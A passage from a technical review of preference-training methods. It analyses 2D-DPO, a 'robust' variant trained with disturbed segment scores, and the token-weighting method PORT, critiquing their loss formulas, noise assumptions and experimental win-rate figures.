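2D-DPO depends on GPT-4o's scores, so Li and colleagues had five people check each item in a random sample of 500. A score counted as wrong if at least three of the five thought so. The researchers also trained their own scorer, based on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, to label further data more cheaply. They rounded its scores and compared them with what they call the true labels, presumably GPT-4o's. The last column of the table shows roughly how often a scorer would match the dataset's scores by always giving the most common one, assuming equal numbers of chosen and rejected sentences.

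| Aspect | GPT-4o's scores accepted by people | Accuracy of the trained scorer | Always giving the most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 87.3% | 74.5% | 51% |
| Correctness | 94.9% | 87.0% | 72% |
| Safety | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99% |
| Completeness | 84.7% | 81.5% | 38% |
| Clarity | 91.1% | 71.5% | 54% |

The safety figures are almost meaningless because nearly every sentence in the dataset is safe, so a scorer that ignored the text would do about as well. For the same reason, the safety score can have made very little difference to training. The other four rows are better evidence that the scores carry information, because the trained scorer's figure is well above the one in the last column in each.

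The human check was probably lenient, because people judged whether GPT-4o's score was acceptable instead of choosing their own score before seeing it. Someone who would have given a 2 or a 4 may still accept a 3.

Over three rounds, Li and colleagues also used the trained scorer to choose and score new training pairs from the Qwen model's own responses. The Arena-Hard win rate rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, 29.8% and then 30.7%, about the same as one run on GPT-4o's scores. The scorer is therefore useful, but it is hard to tell how much the sentence scores contributed without a matching run of iterative DPO.

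Small errors in the scores barely change 2D-DPO's weights. An error of one point on correctness, the aspect with the largest weight, moves a rescaled score by only 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 2. Errors matter more when they change the selection, because a false sentence scored too high can replace a true one. To make 2D-DPO less sensitive to such errors, Shashidhar and colleagues changed its loss to account for disturbed scores.

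## Robust 2D-DPO: training with disturbed segment scores

Shashidhar and colleagues proposed two robust versions of 2D-DPO, one for reversed labels and one for errors in the segment scores. They tested only the second because they think whole labels are seldom reversed in practice, a view that seems inconsistent with the evidence from real datasets.

### Reversed labels

The first version puts the 2D-DPO loss into the rDPO formula. With $\varepsilon$ for the flip rate, the paper prints

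$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{2D}}-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{2D}}}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Both terms contain the same loss, so the fraction simplifies to $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{2D}}$ and the correction disappears. The second loss must be the one for the opposite label, as in the formula of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{2D}}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{2D}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

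The paper describes a flip as a change of sign inside the sigmoid. This is accurate if the two responses have the same number of segments, because 2D-DPO then keeps every segment and forms the same pairs under either label. If one response has more segments, the flip also changes which of them 2D-DPO keeps. Suppose the chosen response has four sentences, scored 3.8, 3.5, 2.0 and 1.3, and the rejected response has two. 2D-DPO keeps the sentences scored 3.8 and 3.5. If the label is flipped, the longer response becomes the rejected one, and 2D-DPO keeps the sentences scored 2.0 and 1.3 instead.

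The second loss therefore requires a fresh selection of segments. The proof that rDPO is unbiased then still applies, because it requires only one loss for each order of the two responses. Changing the sign without selecting the segments again would leave a bias on pairs of unequal length.

Shashidhar and colleagues also prove that $\log\sigma(x)$ equals $\log\sigma(-x)$ only when $x$ is zero, and conclude that ordinary 2D-DPO is robust to flips in that case. But a flip still changes the gradient when the loss is the same. At the first step $x$ is zero for every pair of segments, and a reversed pair has a gradient that pushes the two responses in the wrong directions.

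The formula also uses a single flip rate for all pairs, even though the sentence scores can help identify wrong labels. Reversing a label doesn't change these scores, so a label is more likely to be wrong if the rejected response has much higher scores than the chosen one.

### Disturbed scores

The second version deals with score noise, meaning errors in the numbers given to segments. It draws a disturbance $\delta$ uniformly between 0 and 1, subtracts it from the chosen segment's score and adds it to the rejected segment's score:

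$$\hat r^w_k=r^w_k-\delta,\qquad \hat r^l_k=r^l_k+\delta.$$

This narrows the gap between the two scores by $2\delta$, or one point on average. Shashidhar and colleagues chose this form to make the two responses harder to tell apart, and capped $\delta$ at 1 because they feared larger errors would be unmanageable.

Write $a_k=\beta u_\theta(s^w_k)$ and $b_k=\beta u_\theta(s^l_k)$ for the log-ratios of the paired segments, scaled by beta. The quantity inside the sigmoid, here called the segment margin, becomes

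$$(r^w_k-\delta)\,a_k-(r^l_k+\delta)\,b_k=\underbrace{r^w_k a_k-r^l_k b_k}_{X_k}-\delta\,\underbrace{(a_k+b_k)}_{Y_k}.$$

$X_k$ is the segment margin of ordinary 2D-DPO. $Y_k$ is the sum of the two scaled log-ratios, so it is negative if the two segments have, on balance, become less probable than under the reference model. The robust loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}}=-\mathbb{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma(X_k-\delta Y_k).$$

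The training algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of preference pairs with their segment scores.
2. Draw one value of $\delta$ for each preference pair.
3. For each pair of segments, compute $X_k$ and $Y_k$ and add the term for $X_k-\delta Y_k$ to the loss.
4. Average the gradients over the batch and update the model.

The printed algorithm has a sign error. It sums $\log\sigma(X_k-\delta Y_k)$ and then takes a step to reduce the sum, which would train the model towards the rejected responses. The loss in the main text has the necessary minus sign, so this is probably a typo.

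Although the paper describes the noise as acting on segments, all the segments in a preference pair share one $\delta$. Because the loss is a sum, its average is the same as with a separate draw for each pair of segments, but the updates are noisier. Developers could replace the random draw by averaging the loss over several values of $\delta$ at each step, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has produced the log-ratios.

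More importantly, because $\delta$ is shared, every chosen segment's score falls by the same amount and every rejected segment's score rises by the same amount, so the order of the segments within each response stays the same. The noise therefore never changes which segments 2D-DPO selects, and errors in the scores can do the most harm by changing that selection.

### The noise shifts the scores

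Shashidhar and colleagues don't analyse how their noise affects training, but much of the effect can be derived from the equations. Because $\delta$ is never negative, it shifts the scores as well as spreading them out, with a mean of ½ and a variance of 1/12.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, analysed training with noisy inputs. They showed that noise with a mean of zero acts roughly like a penalty, equal to half the curvature of the loss times the variance that the noise causes. The same expansion works here, with the scores as the inputs and the log-ratios as their coefficients. The difference is that $\delta$ does not have a mean of zero, so the expansion has to start from the shifted margin $\bar m=X-\tfrac12Y$:

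$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(X-\delta Y)\big]\approx\ell(\bar m)+\frac{Y^2}{24}\,\sigma(\bar m)\,\sigma(-\bar m),$$

where $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ as before. The first term is the 2D-DPO loss with every chosen score lowered by ½ and every rejected score raised by ½. The second is a penalty for the scatter. It is never more than $Y^2/96$, because the product of the two sigmoids is at most ¼.

Wager and colleagues found that the approximation was usually accurate but underestimated the penalty for very confident predictions. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) adds that the full series behind the approximation may not converge for logistic loss. Here $\delta$ moves the margin by at most $|Y|/2$ from its average, so the series converges when $|Y|$ is below $2\pi$, or about 6.3.

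The shift is usually much larger than the scatter. The table below shows three states of the model for a chosen segment scored 3 and a rejected segment scored 1. The last column uses the same noise but centred on zero, with $\delta$ between −½ and ½.

| Scaled log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | Segment margin as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1 | 2D-DPO loss | Robust loss | Loss with centred noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
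| 0.5, −0.5 | 2.0 throughout | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| −0.2, −1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.513 | 0.325 | 0.527 |
| 1.0, 0.2 | 2.8 to 1.6 | 0.059 | 0.111 | 0.062 |

In the first row, the chosen segment has gained as much as the rejected one has lost, so $Y$ is zero and the noise cancels. In the second row, both segments have become less probable, $Y$ is −1.2, and the noise raises the margin for every possible $\delta$. The noise's shift lowers the loss by 0.200, while its scatter raises it by only 0.012. Centred noise raises the loss slightly in the second and third rows, as expected of a disturbance.

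### Lowering both responses can pay

In all three rows the chosen segment gains on the rejected one, by 1.0 in the first and 0.8 in the other two. Ordinary 2D-DPO strongly prefers the third row to the second, because a chosen segment with a score of 3 gets three times the weight of a rejected segment with a score of 1. The noise weakens this preference by reducing the penalty for lowering both segments and the reward for raising both.

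When the scores are close, the preference reverses. If both scaled log-ratios fall by $t$, the segment margin changes by

$$(r^l_k-r^w_k+2\delta)\,t.$$

At the average $\delta$ of ½, this is positive whenever the chosen segment's score is less than one point above the rejected segment's. With scores of 3 and 2.5, lowering both log-ratios by 1 reduces the margin by 0.5 in ordinary 2D-DPO but raises it by 0.5 with the average disturbance. The model can then reduce its loss by making both segments less probable, without learning which is better.

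Such pairs are probably common, because 2D-DPO pairs segments with closer scores further down the list, and many sentences in rejected responses have high scores.

DPO already tends to lower the probability of both responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO training lowered the average log-likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected responses across its whole test set. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for both probabilities to go to zero, which it calls probability displacement. Robust 2D-DPO could make this worse, because its noise lowers the loss exactly when $Y$ is negative. Developers could check whether it does by recording the two log-ratios separately during training.

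The disturbance can also reverse the training signal. A chosen segment has the coefficient $r^w_k-\delta$, which is negative when its score is below $\delta$. With a score of 0.4 and a $\delta$ of 0.7, the coefficient is −0.3, and training makes the chosen segment *less* probable. A chosen segment with a score $r$ below 1 is reversed with probability $1-r$. Reversals should be rare with Li and colleagues' weights, because a safe sentence gets 0.4 from safety alone and stays below 1 only if it is poor in nearly every other respect. Lowering the probability of a sentence that really is that bad may be desirable, but the reversal does harm when the score is low by mistake.

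The 2D-DPO formula ignores rejected sentences with a score of 0. One clear benefit of adding $\delta$ to the rejected scores is that these sentences get an average coefficient of ½. This slightly reduces 2D-DPO's tendency to penalise the better sentences of a rejected response more than the worse ones.

These effects all depend on using the raw scores, as the printed algorithm does. The published 2D-DPO code rescales each score to between 1 and 2 and divides by the average for the response. If the noise came before these steps, a chosen coefficient could not turn negative, because even a score of −1 would become 0.75. Dividing by the average would also cancel most of the shift. For two rejected segments with rescaled scores of 1 and 2, the largest possible $\delta$ would change the coefficients only from $0.67\beta$ and $1.33\beta$ to $0.71\beta$ and $1.29\beta$. With only one selected segment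 per response, the noise would have no effect.

### Adding noise does not correct it

Despite the similar name, robust 2D-DPO is a different kind of method from rDPO. rDPO corrects for errors on average, whereas robust 2D-DPO leaves any errors in the recorded scores and disturbs the scores further.

If the recorded scores had been disturbed in the way the method assumes, the chosen scores would be too low by ½ on average and the rejected scores too high by ½. A correction would add ½ to the chosen scores and subtract ½ from the rejected ones. Robust 2D-DPO does the opposite, so the average error in each score grows from ½ to 1.

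An approximate counterpart to rDPO would undo the shift and then subtract the penalty for the scatter. For a recorded segment margin $\hat X=X-\delta Y$, that gives

$$\ell\big(\hat X+\tfrac12Y\big)-\frac{Y^2}{24}\,\sigma\big(\hat X+\tfrac12Y\big)\,\sigma\big(-\hat X-\tfrac12Y\big).$$

Averaged over $\delta$, this loss equals the clean loss $\ell(X)$ to second order. It differs from robust 2D-DPO much as rDPO differs from conservative DPO, with the first method in each pair subtracting the effect of the noise and the second adding more of it.

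Adding noise can still help. Dropout, which deletes input features at random during training, works well for classifying documents, and Wager and colleagues attribute this to a penalty that favours rare but useful features. But this supports using noise as regularisation, whether or not the scores contain errors. It also favours centred noise, which would keep the penalty and remove the shift. Training with $\delta$ between −½ and ½ would be a simple way to test whether the penalty or the shift affects the results.

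### Errors that average to zero

The most benign kind of score noise has a mean of zero and is independent from one segment to the next. If each score has an error with variance $s^2$, the average segment margin is still $X$, and the errors add a penalty of about

$$\frac{s^2}{2}\,(a_k^2+b_k^2)\,\sigma(X_k)\,\sigma(-X_k).$$

This penalises large log-ratios in either direction, so it keeps the model closer to the reference model. With enough data, such errors should make training more conservative without moving the model in the wrong direction. A method that shifts the scores is unnecessary here and may do harm.

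Tests of this kind of noise in language-model training are scarce. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, ran one on a method that learns from numerical rewards for single responses instead of pairs. Their method, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), minimises

$$\frac12\left(u_\theta(y)-\frac{r-\hat V(x)}{\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $r$ is the response's reward, $\tau$ plays the role of beta, and $\hat V(x)$ is a baseline computed from all the scored responses to the same prompt. The researchers trained on UltraFeedback, with the rewards rescaled to a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0. GPT-4o then compared each model's responses with those of a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The judged win rates for the three largest models were:

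| Model | No added noise | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89.1% | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 89.9% | 87.6% | 84.0% |

At the highest noise level, half of the variance in the training rewards is noise, yet the win rates fell by only about 5 points. Oddly, the win rates rose at the lowest noise level in all six models tested, although the automatic measures of similarity to good answers got slightly worse, so the clean and noisy runs may have been evaluated somewhat differently.

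Faye and colleagues attribute the stability to their reward normalisation, but they didn't test any other method under noise. The squared loss is a simpler explanation. In RPO the reward is part of the target, so zero-mean errors largely average out, apart from a baseline shift that is the same for every response to a prompt. In 2D-DPO the score multiplies the log-ratio inside a log-sigmoid, so a penalty remains. The test is therefore only indirect evidence about 2D-DPO, though it suggests that training can still work with a lot of zero-mean noise.

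### Scores that jump a level

Aspect scores are whole numbers, so a realistic error is a jump from one level to another. Shashidhar and colleagues list the study of such errors among the most promising directions for future work.

Language models make such jumps often. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o, the model that scored the 2D-DPO data, rate whole responses from 1 to 5. Reordering the score levels in the prompt, or replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, changed between 16% and 28% of the scores. The change averaged 0.16 to 0.34 points over all responses, so the scores that changed moved by little more than one level on average.

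If 20% of the scores on each aspect except safety move up or down one level at random, the error in a segment's overall score has a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, using Li and colleagues' weights for the five aspects. Robust 2D-DPO's disturbance is large by comparison, averaging 0.5 points, but it is too small for the worst cases. If the scorer gives a false sentence 4 for correctness instead of 0, the overall score is 1.6 points too high, and no $\delta$ between 0 and 1 can offset that.

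One reason to subtract something from the chosen scores is that 2D-DPO selects segments by score. When it keeps the highest-scoring segments of a long chosen response, it favours segments the scorer has overrated, and when it keeps the lowest-scoring segments of a long rejected response, it favours segments the scorer has underrated. If two sentences are equally good and their scores have errors of the size just described, the higher-scoring one is overrated by about 0.1 points on average. Robust 2D-DPO shifts the scores in the right direction to correct this bias, but the shift is about five times too large in this example, and it also applies to responses from which no segments were dropped.

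A more direct remedy is available if the error rates are known. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) describes errors in rewards with a confusion matrix, in which the entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that the scorer reports level $j$ when the true level is $i$. It then replaces each reported reward with a surrogate $\hat R_j$, chosen so that

$$\sum_j C_{ij}\,\hat R_j=R_i\quad\text{for every true level } i.$$

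The average surrogate then equals the true reward. For example, if the safety score, which is either 0 or 4, is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, the equations give a surrogate of 4.5 for a reported 4 and −0.5 for a reported 0. This applies the idea behind rDPO to scores instead of losses. It would remove the shift and leave only the penalty from the remaining scatter. That penalty arises because the scores are inside a log-sigmoid, so the 2D-DPO loss would still not be exactly unbiased.

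Shashidhar and colleagues worry that finding the distribution of the scores is impractical with outside scorers. The surrogates require only the error rates, which people could estimate by carefully rescoring a sample of sentences. The sample would have to be fairly large, because a five-level aspect has 20 separate rates. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. It also notes that errors of this kind can change which policy is best. When they do, an uncorrected method would not find the right policy even with unlimited data.

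### Swapped scores

Shashidhar and colleagues also suggest studying cases in which the scores of the chosen and rejected segments are swapped but the text is not. The segment margin is then $r^l_ka_k-r^w_kb_k$. Their noise produces the same margin when $\delta$ equals the gap between the scores, $r^w_k-r^l_k$. A gap of 2, as between scores of 3 and 1, is outside the range of $\delta$. With scores of 3 and 2.5 the gap is only 0.5, so the method sometimes trains on the swapped scores. Of the score errors considered here, a swap between segments with similar scores is closest to what the method simulates.

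Swapped scores are less harmful than reversed labels. Both scores are still zero or positive, so training never pushes the chosen segment down or the rejected one up, but it pushes each by the wrong amount. If swaps happened at a known rate, the rDPO formula would correct for them, using the loss with the scores exchanged as its second loss. Simulating swaps with $\delta$ makes the loss less sensitive to which segment has the higher score, but it does not recover the loss on the correct scores.

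### A biased scorer

Some scoring errors always go in the same direction. If a scorer gives every segment $c$ points too many, the segment margin becomes $X_k+c\,(a_k-b_k)$. The extra term is $c$ times an ordinary DPO margin for the two segments, so scores that are uniformly too high make 2D-DPO behave more like DPO. The normalisation in the published code would remove most of the effect. Robust 2D-DPO neither simulates nor corrects this error, because it shifts the scores of chosen and rejected segments in opposite directions.

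A bias that differs between sentences is more serious, because it can change which sentences are selected. As Li and colleagues note, clarity scores tend to fall as a response gets longer and more repetitive, though rising completeness scores may partly cancel this. A scorer that favoured confident wording would be a bigger problem, because it could raise the helpfulness and correctness scores of false sentences. Robust 2D-DPO cannot correct either bias, because it shifts the scores of all sentences in a response by the same amount.

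Consistent scores can still be biased. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as judges on five benchmarks. They ran the same scoring prompt twice, then reversed the scale so that the lowest number meant the best response. Even with random sampling turned off, repeating the prompt gave identical scores in 64% to 98% of cases, depending on the judge and the benchmark. In 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the scale caused more disagreement than repeating the prompt. On a set of summaries scored from 1 to 5, Gemma-4-31B agreed with its original score 97.7% of the time when the prompt was repeated, but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. A developer who tested this judge only by repeating the prompt would conclude that its scores were almost free of error.

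Kim and colleagues recommend scoring each response on both scales, converting the scores to the same direction, and averaging them. Developers could do this for segment scores with a second scoring pass. Averaging would reduce errors that depend on the numbering, but a preference for confident wording would probably remain, because the judge reads the same sentence both times.

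## Win rates of DPO, 2D-DPO and robust 2D-DPO

Shashidhar and colleagues tested robust 2D-DPO in four experiments with Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Their version of HelpSteer-2D has 6,400 prompts. Standard DPO had the highest win rate, and all three 2D-DPO results were below the 50% that guessing would give:

| Method | Noise in training scores | Noise in test scores | Training win rate | Evaluation win rate |
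|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | 58.333% | 58.854% |
| 2D-DPO | No | No | 31.25% | 43.281% |
| 2D-DPO | No | Yes | 31.25% | 37.188% |
| Robust 2D-DPO | Yes | Yes | 37.188% | 45.625% |

The two identical training win rates suggest that the researchers trained 2D-DPO once and evaluated it twice. They call its performance without noise satisfactory and conclude that noise harms ordinary 2D-DPO but does not affect the robust version. They don't mention that the 2D-DPO results are below chance or try to explain DPO's lead.

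### What "win rate" means here

The paper's appendix defines the win rate as a ranking accuracy, but this definition doesn't fit the graph it accompanies. Both come from a separate sanity check, in which the researchers trained a smaller Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and plotted its win rate against the sampling temperature. The temperature sets how randomly a model picks its words. It affects a judged win rate, but not a ranking accuracy, which requires no generated text.

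The effect of the noise is better evidence. A model writes its responses without seeing any segment scores, so adding noise to the test scores cannot change a judged win rate. Yet the noise lowered 2D-DPO's win rate by 6 points. The paper also names no judge or opponent, so the main experiments almost certainly measured some kind of ranking accuracy.

It cannot be the ordinary kind, because the ordinary margin depends only on log-probabilities and would not change either. The scores must enter the measure. Most likely, the researchers checked the sign of the quantity inside the 2D-DPO loss, where each score multiplies a log-ratio. For one pair of segments with scores $r^w$ and $r^l$ and scaled log-ratios $a$ and $b$, that quantity under noise is

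$$r^w a-r^l b-\delta\,(a+b).$$

Here are two examples with a chosen segment scored 3 and a rejected segment scored 2. A positive value counts as a correct ranking.

| Scaled log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | Ordinary margin | Score-weighted margin | Score-weighted margin, $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.25 |
| −0.8, −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

In the first row, training has slightly favoured the rejected segment, but the weighted measure counts the ranking as correct because the chosen segment's log-ratio has a larger multiplier. With noise, it counts the ranking as wrong. In the second row, training has favoured the chosen segment, but the weighted measure counts the ranking as wrong without noise and correct with it. In both rows, the ordinary margin disagrees with the noise-free weighted margin.

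Standard DPO's loss has no segment scores, so its 58.9% is presumably an ordinary ranking accuracy. If so, the 15-point gap between DPO and 2D-DPO is a difference between results on two different measures.

### How precise the figures are

The paper doesn't state the size of the test set, but the DPO result probably comes from a smaller one than the three 2D-DPO results. The 2D-DPO results correspond to 277, 238 and 292 correct pairs out of 640, which is a tenth of the dataset. The DPO result, 58.854%, doesn't match any whole number of pairs out of 640, but it does match 113 out of 192. Both 640 and 192 are multiples of 32, the evaluation batch size in the example commands of Rafailov and colleagues' reference code.

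On these sample sizes, each 2D-DPO result has a standard error of about 2 points, and the DPO result has one of 3.6 points. The differences are:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Robust 2D-DPO over 2D-DPO, both tested with noise | 8.4 points | 2.7 |
| 2D-DPO without test noise over 2D-DPO with it | 6.1 points | 2.7 |
| Robust 2D-DPO with test noise over 2D-DPO without it | 2.3 points | 2.8 |
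| DPO over 2D-DPO, both without noise | 15.6 points | 4.1 |

The gain from 37.2% to 45.6% is too large to attribute to the choice of test pairs. The gap between 45.6% and 43.3% is well within the error, so there is no evidence that robust 2D-DPO with noise beats ordinary 2D-DPO without noise. These standard errors are calculated as if the results were independent. If the researchers used the same 640 pairs each time, the standard errors of the first three differences are probably somewhat smaller.

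The errors also leave out variation between training runs, which cannot be measured from a single run per method. The figure 37.188% appears twice, as robust 2D-DPO's training win rate and as ordinary 2D-DPO's evaluation win rate under noise. This may be a coincidence, but if the evaluation result is a copying error, the main finding is unsupported.

### Why 2D-DPO might score below chance

Even the best 2D-DPO result, 45.6%, is 2.2 standard errors below 50%. A model that had learned nothing should score about 50% on an unbiased test, so either the measure is biased or the training went wrong.

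The score weights could bias the measure. If training lowers the probability of both responses, as DPO often does, the chosen response's higher scores give more weight to the drop in its probability, and the weighted margin can be negative even when the model ranks the pair correctly, as in the second example above. But noise of the kind used in training should then change many of these pairs from wrong to right. In the experiment, at least 39 more pairs went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so this bias can explain only part of the result.

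Alternatively, the measure may have left out the reference model. On that stricter test, Chen and colleagues found accuracies of only 40% to 42% for four widely used preference-tuned models. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and a longer text has a lower probability. When Chen and colleagues divided each log-probability by the response's length, the same models scored 53% or 54%. DPO's 58.9% makes a missing reference model a less likely explanation, unless the researchers left it out only for 2D-DPO.

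A third possibility is that training pushed the model in the wrong direction. A model normally ranks its training pairs at least as well as new ones, but both versions of 2D-DPO did worse on the training pairs. The printed algorithm for robust 2D-DPO contains a sign error that would have this effect. The error may be only a typo. The training figures are also weak evidence, since 31.25% could come from a single batch with 20 of 64 pairs ranked correctly. Checking the sign of the loss in the researchers' code could settle the question.

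If the sign was wrong, the robust version's higher score would mean that noise had slowed the learning of the wrong order. With every verdict reversed, ordinary 2D-DPO under noise would be right on 62.8% of pairs, and robust 2D-DPO on only 54.4%. Until the cause is known, a rise from 37% to 46% is poor evidence that robust 2D-DPO learned the preferences better.

### What the experiments leave out

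The most important omission is an experiment with noise in the training scores. Developers worry about wrong scores there because a finished model doesn't use scores. The third experiment added noise only to the test scores, so it shows that the measure is sensitive to noise, which follows from the formula. It doesn't show that noisy scores make 2D-DPO produce a worse model.

The fourth experiment comes closer to that question than its label suggests, because the robust loss is the ordinary 2D-DPO loss on randomly disturbed scores. If training makes one pass through the data, robust 2D-DPO is identical to ordinary 2D-DPO trained on scores that already contain that noise. The methods differ only over several passes, because the robust version draws a new $\delta$ each time. The experiments compare a model trained on clean scores with one trained on disturbed scores, and test both on disturbed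 scores, but they never compare two methods on the same noisy training scores.

The results don't include a test of robust 2D-DPO without noise, which would show whether noise affects it. Its high score under noise could have a trivial cause, because noise can make the weighted margin positive when the model has only lowered the probability of both responses. An evaluation with ordinary margins would reveal this.

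The researchers also didn't try replacing the random noise with a fixed shift of 0.5. Most of the noise's effect on the loss comes from its average, so a fixed shift might work just as well. If it did, the benefit would come from shifting the scores in one direction and have little to do with robustness to random errors.

The experiments also do not test DPO with flipped labels. DPO ignores segment scores, so the noise in these experiments cannot affect it, and a developer worried only about bad scores could use DPO. Wrong labels affect both methods, so reversing the same 20% of labels for DPO and 2D-DPO would show whether selecting and weighting sentences makes those errors more or less harmful.

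Every method needs several training runs with different random seeds, and the model's ranking accuracy needs to be measured before preference training. Without that initial measurement, readers cannot tell whether 2D-DPO lowered the accuracy or whether it was already low.

### The conflict with the original 2D-DPO results

Li and colleagues found that 2D-DPO beat DPO on all their benchmarks, though by only about a point on Arena-Hard for the two instruction-tuned models. The conflict may come partly from the teams measuring different things, because Li and colleagues had a judge compare generated responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found little or no correlation between ranking accuracy and judged win rate in models trained with DPO. It found a weak correlation for IPO, the variant with a squared loss, but only because larger models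 did better on both measures.

However, the difference in measures cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also tracked ranking accuracy during training. They calculated it from the ordinary margin, without segment scores, and 2D-DPO reached a higher accuracy than DPO in less time. These curves may partly reflect how closely each model fitted its training pairs, but Shashidhar and colleagues found the opposite order in training as well as in evaluation.

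The two teams also used different models and training. Li and colleagues started from newer models that had already been trained to follow instructions, while Shashidhar and colleagues used Pythia 6.9B, a base model trained only to continue text. The reference code of Rafailov and colleagues runs supervised fine-tuning before DPO so that the preference data resemble what the model already writes. Shashidhar and colleagues describe this step for their sanity check but not for their main experiments. Skipping it could have hurt every method, though not necessarily by the same amount.

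The loss is a more likely cause of trouble. Li and colleagues rescaled the segment scores, kept the average coefficient equal to beta, and added a small fine-tuning term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen response probable. In their runs, the chosen responses became more probable. The loss that Shashidhar and colleagues print has none of these features. With raw scores averaging about 3, 2D-DPO behaves roughly as if its beta were three times DPO's, so comparing the two methods at the same beta would be unfair.

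The length of training may matter too. Li and colleagues trained for 700 steps with 64 pairs per step, which is 44,800 pairs, or more than four passes through a dataset of about ten thousand. Shashidhar and colleagues had at most 6,400 pairs, and their paper doesn't give the number of steps, the learning rate or beta.

The original results are better evidence on whether 2D-DPO works, because they cover three models and are based on judgements of the text those models write. They support at most a small advantage for 2D-DPO. The Pythia results are too hard to interpret to overturn that finding, but they suggest that 2D-DPO can fail when developers implement it differently.

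### A test that would settle it

A decisive experiment would train every method from the same fine-tuned model, on the same pairs and for the same number of steps. The researchers would tune beta and the learning rate separately for each method, with equal effort. Besides DPO, 2D-DPO and robust 2D-DPO, they would test 2D-DPO with a fixed shift of 0.5 and, to isolate the effect of the scores, a version in which every segment has the same score.

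To test robustness, the researchers would add errors to the training scores and keep them there for every method. Random one-level changes to individual aspect scores would be more realistic than the noise that robust 2D-DPO itself adds, and would not favour that method by design. Separate runs would use flipped labels.

The test measure should not involve segment scores. Ordinary ranking accuracy is quick to compute and would show whether 2D-DPO really falls below chance. The main result should be a judged win rate, because *Preference learning made easy* proves that only a form of win rate respects both people's preferences and how often the model produces each response. The paper also recommends using judged win rates to choose which checkpoint of a DPO run to keep. The researchers should make that choice on separate prompts so that it doesn't inflate the final scores.

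How many test pairs would it take to detect a difference of 2 points? With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, two models tested on separate sets of pairs need

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

pairs each, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their ranking accuracies. For accuracies of 50% and 52%, that is about 9,800 pairs per model. With 640 pairs, the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect is almost 8 points.

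Testing both models on the same pairs requires fewer pairs, because only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. The share of such pairs replaces the square bracket in the formula, to a close approximation. If that share is 20%, about 3,900 pairs are enough.

HelpSteer-2D is too small for this, since its parent dataset has only about ten thousand pairs and most of them are needed for training. According to NVIDIA, the later HelpSteer3 dataset has 40,476 preference samples, which leaves room for a large test set. The researchers would have to pay for segment scores only for the training pairs, since the test pairs would not need them.

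When a judge compares two models' responses directly, distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 4,900 prompts, six times as many as AlpacaEval 2 contains.

More test pairs cannot remove the variation between training runs. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about six runs per method if the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, and about 17 if it is 2 points. The researchers should first run a few seeds of DPO and 2D-DPO, then use the spread to decide how many runs the full experiment needs.

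## PORT: weighting tokens without outside scores

Some methods weight the parts of a response differently without using annotated scores, so errors in such scores can't affect them. They calculate the weights from the probabilities that language models give to individual tokens. The main example is PORT, which Zhu and colleagues designed to protect DPO from flipped labels. TIS-DPO and TLRS-DPO also weight tokens, and their developers tested both with flipped labels.

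### How a flip distorts the gradient

Let $m$ be a pair's margin in the true direction. A correct label contributes the gradient $-\sigma(-m)\nabla m$ and a flipped label contributes $\sigma(m)\nabla m$. Since the two sigmoids add up to 1, a flip changes the pair's gradient by exactly $\nabla m$, whatever the margin. If the pair $z$ has a flip probability of $\eta(z)$, the average error in the gradient is

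$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(z)\,\nabla m\big]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\eta(z)\sum_t\nabla\delta_t\Big],$$

where $\delta_t$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response's $t$-th token minus that of the rejected response's $t$-th token. Zhu and colleagues call this error the gradient bias.

PORT multiplies each $\delta_t$ by a weight $w_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PORT}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t w_t\,\delta_t\Big).$$

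A low weight reduces the damage from a flip, but uneven weights also distort what the model learns from correct labels. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on each error. They then look for weights with an average of 1 that minimise

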